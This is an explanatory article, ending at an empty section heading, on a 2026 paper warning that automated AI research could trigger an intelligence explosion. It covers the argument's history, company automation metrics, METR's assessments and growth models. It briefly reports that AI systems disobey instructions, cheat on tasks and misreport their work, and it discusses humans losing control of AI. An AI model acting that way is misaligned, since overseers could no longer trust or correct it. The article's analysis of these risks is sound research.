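# The September 2026 warning by Hinton, Bengio and frontier-lab scientists about an AI intelligence explosion

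## What the paper says and where the idea comes from

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical episode in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and compress years of progress into months or less. On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers warned in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) that the automation of AI research might soon trigger one. AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces new AI systems: having ideas, writing code, running experiments, training models and testing them. The researchers argue that governments should prepare now, while they still can.

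The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Others include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, along with academics and policy researchers. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, at the University of Cambridge, published the paper. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation where the first author, Alan Chan, works, published a plain-language summary the same day on a page of the same title. The paper is also on arXiv, the public server where most AI research first appears, and has been translated into Chinese.

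Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, called the paper a white paper, which is about right. It is a short policy argument with a couple of pages of mathematics after the references, and it reports no new experiment. The evidence comes from the AI companies' own reports, outside tests of AI systems and economists' estimates. The authors add their own calculations of how many human researchers a company's chips could stand in for and how fast progress might then speed up. Much of the argument therefore depends on the quality of numbers that other people collected.

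### The terms of the argument

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train it, the developer gives it data or scores its attempts at tasks, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers a little after each step. A large training run can take three months or more. Running the trained model on an input to produce an output is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the computing hardware and processing time a company has available. Language models read and write text in tokens, small units that are often a word or part of a word. Chan and colleagues use tokens to measure how much work AI systems can do in a day.

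Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that a company with enough chips to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, could then use the same chips to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies at once, each producing about ten words per second. So a company that trains one system as good as a human researcher gets a whole workforce of them, limited by how much compute each copy needs to do good work.

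Full automation is the point at which AI systems can do all AI R&D work without human labour. Eth and Davidson's practical test is whether the systems could replace any remote R&D worker at the companies that advance the state of the art. Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI system in its own work, before or without public release. Companies use their research systems internally first, so AI systems could be doing a large part of AI R&D before anyone outside the companies had seen them.

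Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. They set no numerical threshold and acknowledge in a note that a precise definition is a task for future work. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, had already called any such threshold fairly arbitrary. Even if they are right, the lack of a threshold is awkward because Chan and colleagues want governments to detect the onset of an explosion, and two officials with the same figures could disagree about whether one had started.

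Chan and colleagues add in another note that a software-driven explosion, in their sense, requires self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the supply of human researchers and chips stops growing. Davidson and colleagues use "explosion" more loosely, so a single large jump in speed when AI systems replace human researchers could qualify even if progress then continued at a constant pace. The difference might matter little to a government facing a tenfold jump.

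### The argument and its hedges

The argument has five steps, and the authors are much surer of some than of others.

The paper starts from the claim that AI systems are taking over AI R&D. Chan and colleagues are confident that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which was not so a year earlier. They also list the systems' failings, which include disobeying instructions, cheating on tasks and misreporting their own work. In the abstract, the authors describe AI systems as "on track" to take over most of AI R&D in the next few years, and perhaps all of it. In the body of the paper, they more cautiously expect "much more substantial" automation over that period and say only that readers should take full automation seriously. This difference matters because the mathematics later in the paper assumes full automation.

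Chan and colleagues next say that this automation could set off a feedback loop. Better AI systems amount to a larger, faster and more skilled research workforce, which then builds even better systems. Other technologies have similar loops; better chips, for example, run better chip-design software. Chan and colleagues think the AI case may differ because AI systems replace humans on a growing share of the tasks, so each software advance speeds up a growing share of the process. To show that research labour matters, they argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

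That thought experiment is weaker than it looks. Taking away nine in ten researchers would hurt almost any laboratory, but adding nine for every existing one might help far less if they all had to queue for the same chips. The authors address this in their third step, where they name four frictions: diminishing returns as the easier discoveries run out, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as long training runs. They claim the loop could overcome all of these, but they hedge this claim the most. They think the evidence on diminishing returns favours an explosion, though it rests on limited data and simplified models. They call the evidence on compute mixed and the evidence on hard-to-automate tasks indirect, and they say data could hold back some fields much more than others. They have no direct evidence on slow processes.

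They conclude from this that there is a coherent path to an explosion and that the existing evidence is consistent with it. That evidence does not show that an explosion will happen, and they do not estimate how likely one is. They also say that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, though they think the newest systems are probably getting close.

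The fourth step covers the effects of an explosion, which could bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades. It could also bring new capabilities faster than society can adapt to them, cause humans to lose control of AI systems, and weaken the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another. Chan and colleagues call these effects uncertain and give reasons why they might be milder. AI systems could surpass humans in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before they do so in general. Laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time. AI might also speed up safety research.

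The fifth step, on what governments should do, contains little of the earlier hedging. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to act "urgently" on three priorities: gain visibility into the automation of AI R&D inside the companies, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its impacts. They argue that these measures have to exist beforehand because an explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking, and once it begins "the window for action may close".

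The argument can support a firm demand with tentative premises because it works like the case for buying insurance. An explosion does not have to be likely. It has to be more than a remote possibility, with very large stakes, and the benefits of preparing have to outweigh the drawbacks. Showing that an explosion is improbable therefore answers only part of the case. Critics have at least as good an objection in the drawbacks of preparing, some of which the authors concede. A government with the power to slow AI research could slow every company except one it favours, and delay would postpone the benefits of AI.

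### Why software comes first

AI systems improve through advances in hardware and software. Hardware advances give developers more chips or better ones. Software advances include nearly everything else: better algorithms, better training data, cleaner code, more efficient ways to train and run models on existing chips, and better management of the research. An intelligence explosion could in principle come from either or both. Chan and colleagues concentrate on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would result from software advances alone.

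They give two reasons. The first is that AI systems are rapidly getting better at AI R&D, which most directly produces software advances. The second is that software has a quicker feedback loop. A company can put an improved model to work on the next research problem almost at once, while a hardware improvement usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction.

Davidson and colleagues had put rough figures on the difference. They divide the hardware side in two, which gives three loops in all:

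| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and other techniques | About three months to train a new leading model |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make a stock of chips |
| Chip production | The quantity of chips | Years to build new factories |

They also expect automation to reach the loops in that order. Software work is entirely virtual. AI companies can generate the data they need for it and have direct access to their own workflows. In chip design, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other firms. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

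Davidson and colleagues estimated about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would produce accelerating progress, and about 90% for all three loops together, setting aside human obstacles such as regulation or war. These estimates are judgements loosely tied to data, but they show why doubts about the software loop don't settle whether an explosion could happen. Chan and colleagues similarly note that AI-driven improvements in hardware would make an explosion more likely. The software loop gets the attention because it could come first and with the least notice, even though it isn't necessarily the more powerful loop.

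It would also be harder to govern with the tools policymakers had mostly been discussing. Eth and Davidson pointed out that most proposals for AI governance relied on regulating hardware, for instance by tracking chips or requiring safety tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. If software improved quickly enough, training a dangerous model would take less and less compute, and a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Officials would have to look at the research itself, which happens inside the companies.

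### From Turing to Eth and Davidson

The idea is about as old as computer science. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) expected that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He also thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) credits Turing with forecasting a rapid takeover and the statistician I. J. Good with a particular mechanism for an intelligence explosion.

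Good (1959) first described the mechanism in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture that IBM's research centre printed in June 1959. He reasoned that once a machine is good enough at design, people can set it to designing a better machine, and an "explosion" will then follow. He thought the result would be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

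The better-known version came a few years later, in a volume that bibliographies date to 1965 or 1966. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Davidson and colleagues end their quotation there, as many writers do, but the longer quotation at Gizmodo includes Good's condition, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Even so, Good's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent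 machine early, and it predicts that the first one will probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

The argument gets its force from repetition. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells out the step that Good left implicit, in which a first AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. But repetition alone does not guarantee an explosion. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, progress can slow to a crawl even though every system is better than the one that built it. Good's short argument does not address this. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky framed it as a question about returns on investment. He asked how much intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent, and treated the answer as an open problem.

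In March 2025, Eth and Davidson used data to try to answer whether software progress alone could keep accelerating after full automation. They assumed that the stock of hardware stays fixed, because sceptics had often objected that AI systems could not build better chips fast enough. They then compared how fast AI software had been improving with how fast the research effort behind it had been growing. They found that software had probably been improving faster, which in their model is enough for an explosion. They gave many caveats, including that they would "definitely be wrong in all sorts of small and subtle ways".

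The September 2026 paper uses the same framework, including the fixed stock of hardware and the focus on what happens after full automation, and Eth and Davidson are among its 22 authors. It is therefore not independent confirmation of the 2025 paper. It adds newer evidence and a longer list of policies, and its author list is very different. In a 3 October post, which 董 (Dong Jing) reported for Chinese readers in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Hinton said that the idea of an intelligence explosion has been around for a long time, but many leading researchers have only recently come to believe that one could happen soon.

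## How much AI research AI systems already do

Most of the evidence that AI systems are taking over AI R&D comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measure their own work and choose what to publish. Their headline figures mostly measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of running time. Estimates of how much faster AI is improving as a result are much smaller.

### Anthropic's counts of code and tasks

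In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that, as of May, the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code. Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps, running code and reacting to the results, without a human prompting each step.

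The 80% figure is a share of lines in production code. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Favaro and Clark consider the 80% figure conservative because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's code and the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no human typed.

The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. They also cite a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. Favaro and Clark expect the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley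 that tests frontier AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and criticised its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. METR's own research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

None of this shows who was directing the work. Favaro and Wright tried to measure that in September in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It tracks how much AI R&D the AI systems perform, how well people oversee the agents' actions, and how the company divides its compute. The main result, cited by Chan and colleagues, is that the share of R&D work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's shorter description is that Claude "leads" this work, and Campbell (2026) used that wording in *Anthropic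 says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May, but in March it had led only about 1% of the R&D. Engineers had Claude writing most of the code well before they handed over whole pieces of work. The 26% figure is therefore closer to what the warning is about, but it depends more on judgment than a count of lines does, because someone has to decide how light supervision must be to count as high-level.

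### OpenAI's count of running time

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' total working time.

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, not the amount of work a person would do in eight hours, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out. An agent could finish a day's work in ten minutes or spend eight hours on a dead end, and the measure would count only the time it ran. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, wrote that the agents produced more than three days of research output for each human day, which is a much stronger claim than OpenAI made.

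Use of the agents also varies widely between researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Writing research and infrastructure code dominated in January. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction. The agents' success rates on tasks researchers gave them, as judged by an AI classifier, generally rose between January and July. However, a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would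 take a human four to eight hours.

OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that its compute had grown a lot over the same period, so the increase can't be due entirely to the agents.

OpenAI concluded that it had met its target of an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The data fit that claim fairly well, provided "under human direction" is taken seriously. OpenAI both set the target and judged whether it had met it. On 18 November, in a second post under the same heading, *Research acceleration* (2026), it added measures of how researchers spend their time and how capable its models are. It described the agents'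 performance as still uneven.

### Longer tasks and the forecast for 2028

Company counts are hard to compare because each company uses a different method. METR's time horizon puts all models on one scale. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs.

To measure an AI system's time horizon, METR hires programmers to do a set of software tasks and times them, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The tasks range from trivial ones to problems that take many hours. One that takes a person about eight hours is to speed up a program for testing financial trades by rewriting parts of it to run on graphics chips. METR then has the AI system attempt the tasks and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which the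 curve crosses 50%. By this measure, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and GPT-5, from 2025, about three hours.

The horizon does not measure how long the AI system itself works, which is often much less. By definition, a system with a 12-hour horizon fails about half of 12-hour tasks, so it is not reliable at them.

Chan and colleagues note that the horizon at first doubled about every seven months, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, they write, by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to complete tasks that take an expert several months. Their note gives no starting value, but according to Favaro and Clark, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks in about March 2026. Doubling every three months from then, the horizon would double nine times by June 2028. That would multiply it by 512, to 6,144 hours, or about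 three years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year.

So the arithmetic gives a far more dramatic result than the several months Chan and colleagues forecast. Their forecast allows for a slowdown in the trend, and the table shows how large a slowdown.

| Time for the horizon to double | Horizon in June 2028, from 12 hours in March 2026 | When it passes three months of work (500 hours) |
|---|---|---|
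| 3 months | About 3 years of work | July 2027 |
| 4 months | About 8 months of work | End of 2027 |
| 7 months | About 1 month of work | Spring 2029 |

The middle row may be the best guide. Favaro and Clark put the recent doubling time at roughly four months, and their own examples suggest that growth has slowed. Claude models went from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to 90-minute tasks a year later, doubling every 2.7 months. Reaching 12-hour tasks took another year, at four months per doubling. Three models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that the three-month figure is a little too short.

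An error in the starting value would matter less. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 were 6 hours instead of 12, the forecast date would be only three months later, assuming the horizon doubles every three months.

A bigger weakness is that METR has been running out of tasks. It found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the top of what it could measure with its existing tasks. A three-month project is about 30 times longer. Its goal also often changes along the way, and nobody has written a scoring rule in advance. A company could tolerate a 50% success rate if it could run several attempts and pick a good one, but it would need a way to tell which attempts were good.

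### Demonstrations and failures

Several experiments have tested AI systems on research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which Favaro and Clark summarise as whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $22 an hour.

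The agents came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment. But humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. The rubric probably mattered a great deal, because an agent that can score its own attempts can keep trying until something works, for far longer than two people can in a week.

The same strength shows up in a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude has to rewrite a program for training a small model so that it runs faster and still gives correct results. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Favaro and Clark warn against expecting similar speedups in real training runs, because the size of these gains depends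 on how inefficient the starting code was.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers deliberately picked 129 moments from real work sessions when a human researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. They showed Claude each session only up to that point and asked it for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the human's or the model's idea was better. The judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's idea 64% of the time, up from 51% for the company's best model the previous November. On 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time. The test is good evidence that the models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than the researchers they work with.

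Chan and colleagues also cite two pieces of work from outside the frontier companies' own reports. The first is PostTrainBench, a benchmark that Rank and colleagues presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. It tests whether AI agents can do post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Chan and colleagues cite it, along with METR's and OpenAI's measurements, for their claim that the best AI systems now complete R&D tasks that take human experts hours to days. The second is an automated system that Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in March 2026. It came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a top machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues point out that workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference. Passing review shows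 that the system could produce an acceptable small paper, but it is weak evidence about whether the system could produce an idea worth building into a frontier model.

Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, citing the model's system card, the document that describes its abilities and risks. Experienced human researchers can complete those tasks, though they need hours or days. This is a significant gap because debugging is a large part of AI research.

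High test scores can mislead too. SWE-bench, a standard coding test, gives a model a real codebase and bug report, and counts the fix as correct if it passes the project's own tests. Models went from low single-digit scores to nearly perfect ones in two years, but Whitfill and colleagues found in March 2026 that many of the changes that pass would not be merged into the project's main code. A fix can pass every test and still be code that nobody wants to maintain. SWE-bench illustrates why *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found existing benchmarks and other evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI R&D.

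### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

If AI systems could instantly do a fraction p of the hours of work in a research project, the project would still need the remaining hours, so it could go at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast. This limit is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If Anthropic's 26% were a share of working hours, research could go at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

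The same rule limits the speedup implied by the code figure. If, for illustration, writing code took up 40% of a project's hours and AI did 80% of it instantly, the project would save 32% of its hours and run about 1.5 times faster. This assumes that no other work gets slower, but people at Anthropic now have so much code to review that Favaro and Clark describe human review as a new bottleneck.

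AI's share of the code can also rise without saving anyone time. If a team that used to write 100 lines a day still writes them, and its agents add 400 lines of minor tools and tidying up, AI's share is 80%, but the important work moves no faster. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, employees said that 27% of their work with Claude was on tasks they would not otherwise have done, such as building optional data dashboards. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because so much of that code would have very little value.

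Researchers also have to wait for chips, and the companies' activity figures don't measure how long. OpenAI itself expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments.

The formula also implies that most of the possible gain comes at the very end, when humans are no longer needed for the last few tasks. Going from 0% to 50% automation at best doubles the speed, but going from 90% to 99% raises the limit from 10 times to 100 times. Small speed-ups today could therefore be followed by very large ones later, which is why Chan and colleagues care so much about full automation.

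### Has progress itself sped up?

An alternative is to measure how fast the models improve. METR did this at Anthropic using non-public internal data, and published the results on 5 November, more than a month after the warning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

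Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

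METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that they were confident faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, or about 1.3 times as fast using the lower figure of 1.4. Either would be a big change for a whole field of research, but both are far below the eightfold rise in code and the staff's own estimate that they were producing four times as much.

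Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's public report in August was more modest, describing its research as significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

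In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug successor systems, a much lower bar than AI systems doing the research themselves. Such help could be a major factor without speeding up the models' improvement. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate.

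## How automated researchers could speed up their own improvement

When each advance is harder to find than the last, progress speeds up only if research labour grows faster than the difficulty. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop that would supply this labour. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce (the number of human researchers needed to match the AI systems' output), and that workforce then builds systems that enlarge it again.

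The second part lets each improvement help produce the next. Without it, automation would bring a single jump in speed, and diminishing returns would gradually reduce that gain.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that most technologies arguably have feedback loops. Faster chips speed up the simulations that engineers use to design better chips, but they don't add engineers, who still have to do the rest of the design themselves. An AI system that can do research, however, is part of the workforce, so if its developers halve the compute it needs, they can run twice as many copies on the same chips.

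Today's systems do only some of the work, so the loop is still fairly weak. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would sustain itself if each one-unit gain in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, raised the productivity of AI R&D by at least 15%. From how much engineers say AI helps them, they roughly estimate that each one-unit gain has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think this figure has been rising. Chan and colleagues cite this work when they say that the gains have not yet reached the threshold.

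Chan and colleagues expect the automated workforce to grow a hundredfold within months or years of full automation, even if efficiency improves no faster than it does now. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Chan and colleagues base their estimate on the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability, which has been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the ability. At those rates, a hundredfold fall takes between about eight months and two years. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall, so software improvements alone would take longer.

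### Twenty million researchers

To estimate how large the workforce would be at the start, Chan and colleagues divide the number of tokens a company can generate in a day by the number that corresponds to a day of one researcher's work. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day, or 10^13. For a researcher-day they use an AI R&D benchmark on which models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The division is then:

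10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researchers

They allow for the tokens per researcher-day being ten times higher or lower, so their estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million automated researchers. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, so even 2 million would be hundreds of times as many.

The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in October 2025 by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Epoch AI checked the daily token count in two ways. First, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a common type of AI chip, for running models, which should be enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Second, ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At a guessed 4,000 tokens per message, plus business use, the total is about 20 trillion tokens a day, which is within that range.

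The researcher-day is much harder to pin down, and the answer depends heavily on how one counts it:

| Basis for a day of human work | Human-equivalent workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Tokens that models produced on an AI R&D benchmark (Chan and colleagues) | 20 million |
| Human thinking speed, about 380 words a minute (Epoch AI) | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 used on METR's software tasks (Epoch AI) | 2.4 to 24 million |
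| Computing power of a human brain (Epoch AI) | 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the two middle methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It included the brain comparison only to show how much lower an older method's estimate is.

All of these figures are based on the chips that now serve OpenAI's customers. To run 20 million automated researchers, OpenAI would have to switch off ChatGPT. If it kept serving most of its customers, it could run far fewer, though possibly still a very large number.

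The estimate also assumes that the AI systems are as good as expert researchers. If they are weaker, running more copies may not make up for it. In the standard growth model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, which is hard to believe. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about mediocre researchers and geniuses, but use it to argue that gains in ability could be worth more than their model allows.

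Another assumption is that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems. In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson wrote that the first AI systems to match human experts might need to think for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces in one. Ten million of them would then do the work of a few thousand people, and the company would have gained little more than a second research department. This would probably not last, because running costs fall quickly. If they fell a hundredfold a year, near the middle of the range in Chan and colleagues' price data, a thousandfold handicap would disappear in about 18 months.

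Tokens are also a poor measure of work. The benchmark average measures how much text the models produced in a run of up to eight hours, whether or not they achieved what a person would have in a day. A model that uses 500,000 tokens on a dead end still counts as one researcher-day. And the work of 20 million copies may overlap. Trammell (2026), who heads economics research at Epoch AI, notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that copies of one model share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

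Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment records. He proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when additional agents stop helping.

The estimate would support Chan and colleagues' point even if it were a thousand times too high. That would still leave 20,000 automated researchers, about twice the number of people all the frontier companies employ, by Epoch AI's rough count. But a large workforce would produce an intelligence explosion only if it kept growing fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the research.

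### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues model this race with an equation that economists use to describe innovation. It goes back to a 1995 model by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is software quality, a single measure of how good AI software is. If A measures efficiency, doubling it means getting the same results from half the compute.
- dA/dt is the rate at which A is rising.
- E is effective research labour, the amount of research work that people and AI systems do.
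- λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.
- β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed workforce improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage keeps falling.

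If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above 0, percentage growth slows. A company can sustain the growth rate by hiring more researchers, but they take a long time to train and their supply is limited.

Once research is fully automated, E depends on how many automated researchers the company can run. Suppose first that every software improvement reduces the compute needed to run an AI system. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E doubles too. This gives E = kA, where the constant k depends on how many chips the company has.

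If every improvement makes training more efficient, the company gets a more capable system from the same chips, and the number of copies can stay the same. To keep E = kA, Chan and colleagues have to assume that a system trained with twice the efficiency is worth twice as many researchers. They call this assumption potentially questionable, and there is little evidence for or against it.

Putting kA in place of E gives:

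dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A turns this into a percentage growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on the right is positive, and the growth rate rises every time the software improves. Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort as r = λ/β, so growth accelerates when r is above 1. The growth rate stays constant when r is 1 and falls when r is below 1, though the software still improves.

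Eth and Davidson illustrated this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before.

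Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The number of researchers doubles each time, so doublings come faster if the number of papers needed for each one grows by less than a factor of two, and slower if it grows by more. In the equation, r is about 0.6 in the version that fizzles and about 1.7 in the one that explodes.

Much depends on what A stands for. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord derives the same result for efficiency and remarks that it describes a labour explosion: the AI researchers become more numerous without becoming any cleverer. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because a company could also put its automated researchers to work on making the systems more intelligent. (Readers who compare the two papers should know that Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β.)

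Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, which happened in 49% of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs.

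In that model, an explosion also doesn't require full automation. Progress can accelerate without limit if the human share of the work shrinks quickly enough, even though it never quite reaches zero. Chan and colleagues' equation starts from full automation because that makes the mathematics simpler, but an acceleration might begin earlier.

### From 4.5 months to five weeks

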